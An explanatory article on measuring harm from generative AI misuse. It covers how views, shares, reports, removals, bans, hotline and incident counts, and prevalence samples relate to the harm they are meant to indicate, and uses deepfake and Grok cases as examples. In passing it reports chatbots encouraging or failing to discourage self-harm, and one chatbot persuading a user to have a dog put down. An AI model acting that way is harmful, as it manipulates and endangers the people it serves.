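# Combining misuse signals into valid measures of harm from generative AI

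## What a harm index is meant to measure

A harm index for generative AI is a single number that should rise when the technology does more damage and fall when it does less. Damage is hard to count directly, so index builders use signals, which are recorded counts that may carry information about harm. Platforms publish counts of views, shares, user reports and removals of harmful content. AI companies publish the number of accounts they ban, hotlines publish the number of complaints they receive, and researchers keep databases of incidents from the news. Builders scale, weight and combine several of these signals to produce a composite index.

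Take an invented example. A platform tracks sexualised deepfakes, meaning synthetic sexual images of real people, over two quarters.

| Signal | First quarter | Second quarter | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.8 |
| Shares | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0.8 |
| User reports | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Removals | 400 | 1,200 | 3 |

The platform estimates views and shares from random samples that reviewers label, and counts reports and removals from its own logs. In the second quarter, the report button became easier to find and engineers installed a new detector.

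An analyst divides each signal by its first-quarter value and averages the ratios to get (0.8 + 0.8 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.65, indicating that harm is up 65%. A second analyst objects that removals protect people and should lower the index, and so replaces the removals ratio of 3 with 1/3. The average is now 0.98, which would mean harm is slightly down. This substitution is an accepted method. Mazziotta (2024), in *The perfect composite index does not exist*, lists the reciprocal as one way to reverse an indicator that moves in the opposite direction to what the index measures.

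The analysts cannot settle which of them is right by doing more arithmetic. In both averages, half the weight is on reports and removals, which the new button and the new detector probably affected. The best-supported finding is that views and shares, which the platform estimated the same way in both quarters, fell by 20%. But that finding covers only views and shares on one platform. Whether harm fell depends on what "harm" means, and neither analyst has defined it.

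### From request to injury

A deepfake passes through several hands before it hurts anyone, and each signal comes from a particular point on the way.

| Link in the chain | What happens | Signals from this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Someone asks a model for the image | Refused prompts, account bans |
| Output | The model produces it | Counts of generated images |
| Publication | Someone posts it | Counts of posts, detector alerts |
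| Viewing | Other people see it and pass it on | Views, shares |
| Reporting | A viewer or the victim complains, and the platform may act | User reports, hotline reports, removals |
| Injury | The person in the image suffers | Victim surveys, lawsuits, some incident entries |

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind much of this chain, from training datasets and "nudifier" apps to distribution sites and the search engines that lead people to them. It describes psychological, physical, financial and reputational injuries, and notes that some victims also withdraw from online life.

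A company sees only the requests that reach its own systems. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. When someone runs such a model on a home computer, that use does not appear in any company's counts of refused prompts or banned accounts.

Output counts have a different weakness, as estimates from the Grok episode of December 2025 and January 2026 show. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was posting sexualised images on the social network X in bulk. The New York Times (2026) ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group,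 judged about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly different period to be sexualised, and extrapolated to more than three million images of women, men and children. Its figure for children, over 23,000, is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could change it by about a fifth in either direction. The two totals use different definitions, periods and methods, so one can't be used to correct the other.

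Both are also counts of images rather than harm events, which are single occurrences of damage to a person, group or institution. An output count gives the same weight to an image that three strangers saw as to one that circulated at the victim's school. Incident databases have the opposite problem, because one entry can cover many images. For example, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor and covers around three million images.

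People may still be able to view an image after the post containing it is removed. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, images from removed posts still opened through their direct URLs, and 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

Surveys come closest to measuring the harm itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites one with over 16,000 respondents in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Such a survey can cover images from any tool and any site, which no company log can do, but it misses victims who never found out. The links also need not occur in order. Ding and colleagues count the threat to create or distribute an image as abuse in itself, so a blackmailer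 can cause harm without publishing anything.

Harm can also move from the platform being measured to others. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after MrDeepfakes, a notorious deepfake site, shut down just as a US federal law against such images was about to pass. They compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with sections for other kinds of pornography, and found that both sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose. The study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown, but it shows that a fall in views on one platform is not enough to conclude that fewer people were hurt.

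### Constructs and indicators

The construct is what an index should measure, and the builder states it before choosing any data. "Deepfake harm" becomes a construct only when the builder specifies it, for example as "the number of people in a country whom sexual deepfakes injure in a year". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish four levels: a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term; a systematised concept, which is an explicit definition tied to observable things; the measuring instruments; and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Both analysts in the invented example skipped the systematised concept in this way.

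A fill-in sentence helps prevent the jump. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period. For the invented platform, one question could be "Among all content views on the platform, how many show a sexualised deepfake per quarter?" The sampled views would nearly be enough to answer this if the total number of views were known. Another question could be "Among women with photographs online, how many learn each year that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them?", which can't be answered from any of the four signals.

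The template also requires a choice between a total and a rate, which can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of such conversations fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they rely heavily on OpenAI's data for ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. But the total and the rate would still move in opposite directions even if the estimates were off by a good deal, so an index of "chatbot harm" that doesn't specify which one it measures could show either a rise or a fall.

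Some real indices lack a clear construct. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, contains an incident index that combines harms that happened, misuse that companies stopped, and harms that plaintiffs allege in court. The report describes the index as measuring "how often does frontier AI go wrong, or nearly so", and admits that it is a very noisy signal even of that. A year in which companies caught more misuse before it did damage would look worse on this index.

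An indicator is a signal that an index builder has linked to a construct with an argument. For instance, sampled views can indicate how widely deepfakes circulate. The argument can take two forms, which lead to different mathematics.

A reflective indicator is a signal that the construct causes. In the usual notation,

$$y_p = \alpha_p + \lambda_p \eta + \varepsilon_p$$

where $\eta$ is the construct, $y_p$ the signal, $\alpha_p$ its baseline, $\lambda_p$ the strength of its response and $\varepsilon_p$ everything else that affects it. If the construct is the circulation of sexualised deepfakes on a platform, shares are a reflective indicator: more circulation should mean more shares, and more views along with them.

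A formative indicator is a component of the construct. The index is then a weighted sum with no error term,

$$C = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Qx_Q$$

and the weights $w$ express how much each component $x$ matters. If the construct is the total harm that generative AI does in a country, money lost to voice-clone fraud is a formative indicator. It can rise in a year when deepfakes decline, and the total still needs it.

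Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, gather three checks for telling which kind one has. Imagine that the construct changes: if every indicator should follow, they are reflective. Drop one indicator: reflective ones are roughly interchangeable, whereas losing a component alters what the index means. Then ask whether the indicators have to correlate. Reflective ones do. Components can move together, in opposite directions or independently. (Bollen and Bauldry also split the formative family, separating causes that only partly determine an underlying variable from items that simply enter a weighted sum. A harm total is a weighted sum.)

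An index builder who treats a formative indicator such as fraud losses as reflective may discard it as a bad measure because it correlates poorly with deepfake views. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against deleting components on such statistical grounds and against choosing indicators only because they are available. Kruasom also argues that a weighting rule does not establish what the resulting score means.

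Removals fit neither role well. More deepfakes in circulation should produce more removals, which makes them look reflective. But a better detector produces more removals from the same circulation, and each removal can reduce later views. The count mixes harm with effort against harm, which is why 3 and 1/3 both seemed reasonable. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses a similar case, an innovation index that adds research spending, an input, to new products, an output. An index of innovation performance should include only outputs, or outputs per unit of input. By that reasoning, the deepfake index should exclude removals. The other three ratios average 1.2, and the entire rise comes from user reports.

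### Valid for which use

The validity of a harm index is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of it for a particular use, so each new use needs its own argument. Wallach and colleagues likewise argue that an AI evaluation validated in one context needs to be examined again in the next. An interpretation can be invalid because the signals miss part of the harm the index is meant to measure, as when none of them comes from victims. It can also be invalid because the signals are affected by something unrelated to that harm, such as the position of a report button.

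Early warning tolerates the most error, because a safety team wants to hear quickly that something may have changed and can accept false alarms. The doubling of user reports justifies spending an afternoon reading the reported posts, even if the new button turns out to explain the whole increase. Averaging makes an index less useful for early warning, since the second analyst's 0.98 hides the doubling. Long periods do too, and Mengesha and colleagues concede that their comparison of two periods cannot detect a spike that reverses within one of them.

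A claim that harm itself went up or down requires more of the data. Constant bias doesn't distort the trend, because a platform that always misses half its deepfakes still gets the ratio between quarters right. Mengesha and colleagues rely on bias cancelling out in this way, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed. On the invented platform, that condition may not hold, because both the reporting rate (the share of harmful views or events that someone reports) and the detection rate (the share of harmful items that the company finds) may have changed.

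An index can compare companies only if its signals also relate to harm in the same way on every platform. Suppose a rival platform carries just as many deepfakes but has no detector. It will record few removals, so an index that counts removals as harm will rank it as safer.

A funder choosing between work on deepfakes and work on voice-clone fraud needs the amount of each harm in a common unit, and preferably an estimate of how much harm the next pound would prevent. A ratio of 1.65 supplies neither, since a 65% rise in a small harm can be less than a 5% rise in a large one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a useful test, which is whether the same action is justified under each possibility the evidence leaves credible. Drawing a larger labelled sample passes this test when the ratio could be 1.65 or 0.98, but hiring 65% more moderators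 fails it.

### Ten steps, and where harm data strain them

The standard procedure for building a composite index is the OECD handbook's sequence of ten steps:

1. Theoretical framework: define the phenomenon and its parts.
2. Data selection: choose indicators for relevance and quality.
3. Imputation: estimate missing values.
4. Multivariate analysis: examine how the indicators relate.
5. Normalisation: put them on a common scale.
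6. Weighting and aggregation: combine them.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: vary the choices and see what moves.
8. Back to the data: find out which indicators drive the result.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with outside measures.
10. Visualisation: present the result clearly.

The handbook is for people who rank countries. Its running example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, combines eight indicators, such as patents per head and mean years of schooling, for 72 countries. A platform may be able to double its user reports in a quarter by redesigning a form, but a government cannot double its citizens' years of schooling that way. The platform also decides which of its counts to publish.

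In the first step, the framework should follow from what is desirable to measure, but someone building a harm index mostly has to start with whatever companies release. The second step is to scale by size so that large and small units can be compared. For AI harms, the right measure of size is exposure, the opportunities for harm to occur, but as Mengesha and colleagues note, outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or how many conversations they have with it.

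Missing data are a harder problem. Most imputation methods assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, and the OECD handbook says no statistical test can detect when it does. Harm data probably violate this assumption, because victims may stay silent when the abuse was severe, attackers hide what they do, and companies with embarrassing figures have a motive to withhold them.

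There are usually too few cases for the fourth step, multivariate analysis. The handbook advises against it when the sample is small relative to the number of indicators, and a harm index may cover five companies over six quarters. The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* had three annual data points, and several series were missing for the base year.

Extreme values distort normalisation, and harm records can easily contain them. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news-based reports, for their self-harm question, the matching entries recorded 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.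 Any scale that runs from the lowest value to the highest would place every ordinary year close to zero.

The builder must decide at the sixth step how far a low value on one signal can cancel a high value on another, a property called compensability. A plain average allows full cancellation, and a geometric mean allows less. At the ninth step, the builder must compare the index with an outside measure, but authoritative ones rarely exist for AI harms.

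The handbook also leaves out some of the topics that matter most for a harm index. It excludes leading indicators, which give early warning of turning points in the economy, because they rest on different statistical methods. It defers other subjects to future editions, including data that follow the same units over time and the relation between composite indices and the theory of cause and effect indicators.

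## What views, shares, reports and removals each record

The size of a signal depends on how much harmful material reached a given stage between request and injury, and on how likely someone at that stage was to record it. In the deepfake example, one platform counts all four signals, but each has a different unit and can be inflated in different ways.

| Signal | Unit | What multiplies it | When harm rises | When enforcement rises |
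| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views | One display of an item | Recommendations, autoplay, repeat viewing | Up | Down |
| Shares | One use of the share button | Ease of sharing, size of audience | Up | Down |
| User reports | One complaint | The reporting rate | Up | Either way: a clearer button adds reports, faster removal prevents them |
| Removals | One item or copy taken down | The detection rate, mistaken removals | Up, if detection stays the same | Usually up |

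Views of offensive content can fall without users behaving better. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In the first trial, Nextdoor hid a comment by default if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. People saw fewer offensive comments, but their behaviour did not change.

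Share counts miss content that people pass on by other means. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of teenagers on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, between 5% and 8% of each age group said they screenshot and share harmful videos. A share counter would probably not record those screenshots. Share counts also include both users who share a deepfake to humiliate someone and users who share it to warn others, without separating them.

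### User reports and the reporting rate

The expected number of user reports is

$$E[R] = rV$$

where $V$ is the number of harmful views and $r$ the reporting rate. In the first quarter of the example, 500 reports from 1,000,000 views give a rate of 5 per 10,000 views. In the second, 1,000 reports from 800,000 views give 12.5 per 10,000. Reports doubled while views fell by a fifth, so the reporting rate rose 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 times. The new button could explain this, and so could a shift towards crueller images that viewers report more readily.

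The equation assumes that every report concerns a real deepfake. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five pre-registered experiments in which Americans read mock comments and flagged any they found offensive and would normally report. In four of the experiments, they flagged between 47% and 60% of abusive comments and between 1.3% and 3% of merely critical ones. Participants distinguished the two well, but if critical comments outnumber abusive ones by between 20 and 36 to one, depending on the experiment, half of all flags will still fall on comments that aren't abusive.

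City governments have a similar problem with fallen trees and potholes. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that without information on duplicates, the data cannot separate how often incidents happen from how readily people report them. Their solution is to use repeat reports. The first report establishes that an incident exists, and the speed at which more reports arrive gives the reporting rate:

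$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{M}_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}$$

Here $\tilde{M}_i$ is the number of further reports about incident $i$ between the first report, at time $s_i$, and the end of observation, at time $e_i$, for example when an inspector arrives. Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported street-tree problems at three times the rate of people in Queens, after adjusting for the type of incident.

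A platform could adapt this method by replacing elapsed time with views. Suppose 100 deepfakes drew 40,000 more views and 50 more reports after their first report. The estimated reporting rate would be 12.5 per 10,000 views, the same as in the second quarter. This would probably be too high for deepfakes in general, because viewers are likely to find the posts that get a first report especially objectionable. The method also fails if moderators remove every post after one report.

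### How much reporting varies

In a survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 for Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025), 36% of those who had experienced harm online had reported it to the platform. The reporting rate ranged from 59% for sexual abuse or harassment by other children to 17% for nude or semi-nude images of another child. If the second kind of harm replaced the first, reports could fall by about 70% even if just as many children were harmed.

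Some victims are also more likely to report harm than others. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help, 54% had reported harm, compared with 33% of other children. An index built from reports would therefore overstate the first group's share of the harm.

The survey's comparison of platforms is harder to use. Of the children who had reported something, 31% did so on Roblox and 15% on YouTube, but those shares also depend on how many children use each platform and what they encounter there. Knowledge of the tools may also matter, since 31% of the children on YouTube did not know how to block or report, compared with 15% on WhatsApp.

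These percentages can't be used directly in the equation, because they measure how many people have ever reported something, not the share of harmful views that lead to a report. The two can differ widely. Enock and colleagues cite one survey in which 60% of social media users who knew about reporting tools had used them at least once, and another, by the UK regulator Ofcom, in which only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they saw. People may also complain to someone other than the platform. Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* presents Ofcom data in which the share of children who told an adult about harmful content rose from 10% before new child-safety duties took effect in the UK to 15% afterwards. Platforms' report counts would not include this increase.

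Interface studies suggest why a redesign could change how often users report content, but not by how much. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) examined teenagers' use of safety settings on four platforms and found that users had to know to long-press or open an overflow menu to see the report option, which some participants struggled to find. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes a preliminary European Commission finding that Facebook and Instagram make users take unnecessary steps to report illegal content and use deceptive designs that may discourage reporting.

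People are more likely to report abuse when it targets their own group. Enock and colleagues showed participants the same abuse aimed either at their own side of a political dispute or at the other side. They report that participants were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side, but these figures appear to compare odds rather than rates. In the experiment on misogynistic abuse over abortion, participants flagged 65.4% of abuse aimed at their own side and 53.7% of abuse aimed at the other, so the rate for their own side was about 22% higher. On a platform where one side is much larger, abuse of the smaller side would produce fewer reports per view.

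None of these studies compares reporting rates between languages, so their results can't be used to correct for reporting differences in an index that spans several language communities. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes collecting the public's reports about deployed AI systems, does point to statistical methods for estimating how reporting differs between groups.

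### Why removals have no fixed sign

The expected number of removals, if the platform removes everything it identifies as harmful, is

$$E[M] = dH + F$$

where $H$ is the number of harmful items, $d$ the detection rate and $F$ the number of harmless items removed by mistake. User reports are one route to detection, so the new report button may have raised $d$ along with the new detector.

Removals tripled in the example. If there were no mistaken removals, the factors by which $d$ and $H$ changed must multiply to 3, and very different pairs of factors fit that result.

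| Change in detection rate | Implied change in number of deepfakes |
| --- | --- |
| None | Tripled |
| Tripled | None |
| Rose 3.75 times | Fell by a fifth, as views did |
| Rose sixfold | Halved |

Only the first row would justify counting the whole increase as harm. Mistaken removals add more uncertainty. If the new detector took down 600 harmless images, correct removals rose by only half, from 400 to 600. Without $d$ and $F$, the analysts cannot choose between 3 and 1/3.

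Some platforms now publish a figure that looks like $d$. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest ones to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, including recall, the share of violating items that a system catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected these figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Recall was 0.99 for X, 0.73 for Instagram, 0.52 for Facebook and 0.0015 for user content on YouTube. A thousand correct automated removals would imply about 1,900 violating items at Facebook's recall and about 667,000 at YouTube's.

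YouTube's systems are unlikely to be hundreds of times worse than X's. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable. Recall also covers only automated systems, whereas the detection rate includes items that users and moderators find. Even where recall is credible, it may not hold for every language. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven.

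### Audits of the EU's moderation records

The DSA also gives researchers two counts of the same enforcement. Platforms must file a statement of reasons for each moderation action in a public Transparency Database, and they publish totals in periodic transparency reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days and found that a significant fraction were inconsistent.

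The EU standardised the transparency reports from July 2025. To test whether that had helped, Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million database records from eight platforms with the first standardised reports. The table shows how many actions each source counts that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The counts from the two sources should roughly match.

| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
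| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Snapchat, by contrast, filed about 1.76 million records of actions that followed outside notices of illegal content, but counted 2,961 such actions in its transparency report. Trujillo and colleagues cannot determine which source is more accurate, and comparing the two would not reveal actions that a platform left out of both.

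The labels are especially unhelpful for counting deepfakes. Almost all of X's roughly 218,000 records concerned synthetic media, while TikTok, with 169 million records, never used that content type. A ranking by synthetic-media removals would therefore put X far above TikTok, regardless of how much synthetic media each platform carried. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, also found that X described 99% of its actions as purely manual while reporting no delay. They consider this implausible because deepfakes are hard to detect by hand at scale.

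Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024 to see whether platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections. They found little sign of a change, but one might not have shown up in the records. On average, platforms gave a catch-all reason, roughly "outside the scope of the service", for 41% of actions, compared with 43% when the database was new. A surge on TikTok on 10 May came from a mass suspension of accounts, but the records did not show what prompted it. The clearest election-related surge was on LinkedIn on 11 September, when the company acted against misleading comments posted about 45 days earlier.

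Delays like this can put a removal in a different period from the harm. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median item in Pinterest's records was 372 days old when the platform acted. Platforms can also be slow to file their records. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median record reached the database 31 days after the decision. An analyst who dates removals by submission would see quiet weeks and surges caused by when X filed its records.

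Totals within a single series can be misleading too. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram's content removals fell from 76.3 million in its first DSA report to 6.8 million in its fourth, with no explanation. The total halved between the first two reports, but 71.4 million of the removals in the first belonged to no named category. Over the same interval, removals in the named categories other than spam rose from 4.9 million to 6.0 million.

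### Counting the same harm more than once

Suppose a single deepfake gets 50,000 views, 1,000 shares, 60 reports and one removal. It raises all four signals, so an index that combines them counts one post four times. Shares also produce views, so the two signals overlap. In the two-quarter example, shares were 2% of views in both quarters, so the shares ratio equals the views ratio, and a plain average gives half its weight to what may be one piece of evidence.

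If the signals are reflective indicators, they should move together anyway, so the main danger of overlap is that someone could mistake four signals for four independent confirmations. In a formative total, overlap adds the same damage more than once. A platform could avoid this double counting by linking its records for each post. Outsiders can't do this with the EU database, because its records don't identify specific pieces of content.

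Reports and removals also don't correspond as closely as the example suggests. In its fourth DSA report, Instagram counted 163,760 notices of allegedly illegal content and removed content in 38,975 cases, or 24%. The other notices may have been mistaken, or Instagram may have been too lenient. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) notes that civil society groups often report content they believe breaks the rules, only for platforms to reply that it does not. The number of notices can also differ from the number of items reported, because a notice can cover several items and an item can be reported more than once.

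Duplication within a signal can be just as large. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos that year, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years.

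Whether to remove duplicate files depends on what the index measures. An index of how widely abuse images circulate should keep the copies, since each new viewer may add to the victim's injury. To measure how many children suffer abuse, an index should count each child once, and removing duplicates isn't enough because one child can appear in many different files.

### Bans, referrals, incident entries and lawsuits

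The remaining signals depend even more on institutions.

| Signal | Unit and counter | What multiplies it | When harm rises | When enforcement rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account bans | Accounts, counted by the company | Accounts per offender, detection rate | Up, if detection stays the same | Usually up |
| Hotline referrals | Reports passed to police, counted by the hotline | Legal duties, detail in company reports | Up | Up |
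| Incident entries | Events, counted by database editors | Press attention, editors' effort | Up, but unevenly | Either way |
| Lawsuits | Filings, counted by courts | New laws, lawyers' interest, claimants per case | Up, after a delay | Either way |

One person can open many accounts, so the number of banned accounts can exceed the number of offenders. Even the number of banned accounts can be uncertain. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the account terminations in Instagram's transparency reports with those in the EU database. Between the third and fourth reporting periods, terminations rose by 3% in the reports, from 18.0 to 18.5 million, but by 89% in the database, from 12.6 to 23.7 million.

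Changes in reporting law can strongly affect hotline counts. A 2024 US statute, the REPORT Act, required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline. Enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025 and trafficking reports by 323%, and NCMEC says the law affected both. Five companies filed more than 75% of all reports, so a change at one of them can alter the total.

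NCMEC classes a report as a referral only if the company has supplied enough information for police to act on, such as user details and a possible location. It classes other reports as "informational", including those about viral imagery that many people have already reported. NCMEC noted improvements in early 2026 in reports from xAI and the dating app Grindr, among others. Referrals from these companies could therefore rise without any rise in abuse.

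Incident databases favour newsworthy harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 incidents from two public databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear. Li and colleagues warn that reporting bias may also hide how common different harms are.

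A lawsuit can represent one victim or thousands, and many victims never sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe. That may well be true, but a similar pattern would appear if lawyers were becoming more willing to bring such cases.

### Harm done, attempted and prevented

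Many of these counts combine damage that happened with damage that someone attempted or prevented. An AI company that bans a user for requesting a deepfake adds one ban to its count, whether it stopped the user's only attempt or acted after the user had posted ten images.

CyberTipline reports of online enticement have the same ambiguity. The category covers communication with someone the offender believes to be a child, so it can include cases where the offender was not communicating with a child. Of the 1.4 million enticement reports in 2025, more than 80,000 concerned sextortion, and more than 800 involved an offender who travelled to meet a child. NCMEC's category for AI-generated abuse material likewise combines possessing, generating and attempting to generate it.

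Researchers can themselves mix actual harm with assumed harm. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether an incident had caused actual harm, they coded the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significant harm. This is reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but a count of harm events would need to separate such cases from confirmed harm.

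Removals are the most important case for the deepfake index. Taking down an image before anyone sees it prevents harm, while taking it down after a million views comes mostly after the harm is done. Dates alone distinguish these cases poorly. Tessa and colleagues found that four platforms had filed records that dated moderation before publication. TikTok filed more than 12,000 of them on a single day, about 0.1% of that day's records. An analyst who searched the database for content stopped before publication would select exactly these errors. The number of views at removal would be much more informative, since a removal at zero views is prevention and any earlier views count as exposure to harm.

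## Turning counts into rates

In the invented example, views of sexualised deepfakes fell from 1,000,000 to 800,000 in a quarter. If total views also fell by a fifth, the share of views showing a deepfake stayed the same. If total views doubled instead, that share fell by 60%. Dividing the count by total views distinguishes these cases, but the analyst then has to estimate two numbers instead of one.

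### Sampling what people see

For a platform, the most useful rate is usually prevalence, the share of all views that show harmful content. Facebook (2019) compares it to measuring a pollutant as a percentage of the air. People may see harmful content because the platform catches it late, takes time to review it, wrongly leaves it up or never finds it. Prevalence covers all four cases, including the last two, which removal counts miss entirely.

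The platform first draws a random sample of views. Because it samples views rather than posts, a post that people saw a million times is a million times likelier to enter the sample than one they saw once. Reviewers then label each sampled item. In Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), the company describes sending samples to reviewers in different languages and regions, since hate speech depends on cultural context. Next, the analyst weights each harmful view by the inverse of its chance of selection:

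$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of views, $y_i$ is 1 if sampled view $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that view $i$ had of entering the sample. If every view had the same chance, the estimate is simply the harmful share of the sample, and an approximate 95% interval for a sample of $n$ views is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

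If reviewers find 1,050 harmful views in a sample of a million, the estimate is 0.105% and the interval runs from 0.099% to 0.111%.

### Why rare harms need large samples

Suppose the platform in the example had 10 billion views in the first quarter. A million deepfake views would then be one in 10,000. A simple random sample of 100,000 views would contain about ten deepfake views, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth, the platform would need to label about 3.5 million views in each quarter. With a smaller sample, the fall from 1,000,000 to 800,000 could easily be noise.

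For still rarer harms, a day's sample may contain no harmful views, in which case the platform can report only an upper limit. Zero harmful views in a sample of 100,000 is compatible with any prevalence up to about 0.003%.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of views that reviewers need to label. The platform uses a model to sort views by risk, samples the risky group more heavily and uses the weights to correct for the oversampling. In the table below, the model flags 1% of all views as risky, and reviewers label 50,000 views from the flagged group and 50,000 from the rest.

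| Design, with 100,000 labelled views | Approximate margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | ±62% |
| Stratified, flagged group contains 80% of deepfake views | ±40% |
| Stratified, flagged group contains 95% of deepfake views | ±21% |

The gain depends mostly on how few deepfakes the model misses. In the second design, reviewers expect to find about 400 deepfake views in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group. But that one view represents so many unlabelled views that it adds 0.002 percentage points to the estimate, a fifth of the true prevalence. Skipping the unflagged group would remove this noise but would also leave out every deepfake the model missed.

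*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that draws weighted samples like this every day. A language model that can process images labels the items, and the developers check its labels against a trusted set. The same sample can be broken down in many ways, although the estimate for any group with only a few harmful views will have a wide interval.

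### What Meta and YouTube publish

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes prevalence for separate policy areas. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes most areas as stable and lists these exceptions:

| Content | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
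| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The explanation for nudity may be incomplete. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The fall could therefore come partly from a change in who or what labels the sample.

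Something similar had just happened on Instagram, where the prevalence of nudity went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Social Media Today quotes almost the same explanation for increases in several categories one quarter earlier. The ranges can account for sampling error but evidently not for changes in labelling, so even though the two Instagram ranges don't overlap, they don't show that nudity became more common.

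Meta also revises old figures. According to its *Corrections and adjustments*, Meta first estimated that violent content made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, then raised its estimate to about 0.07%.

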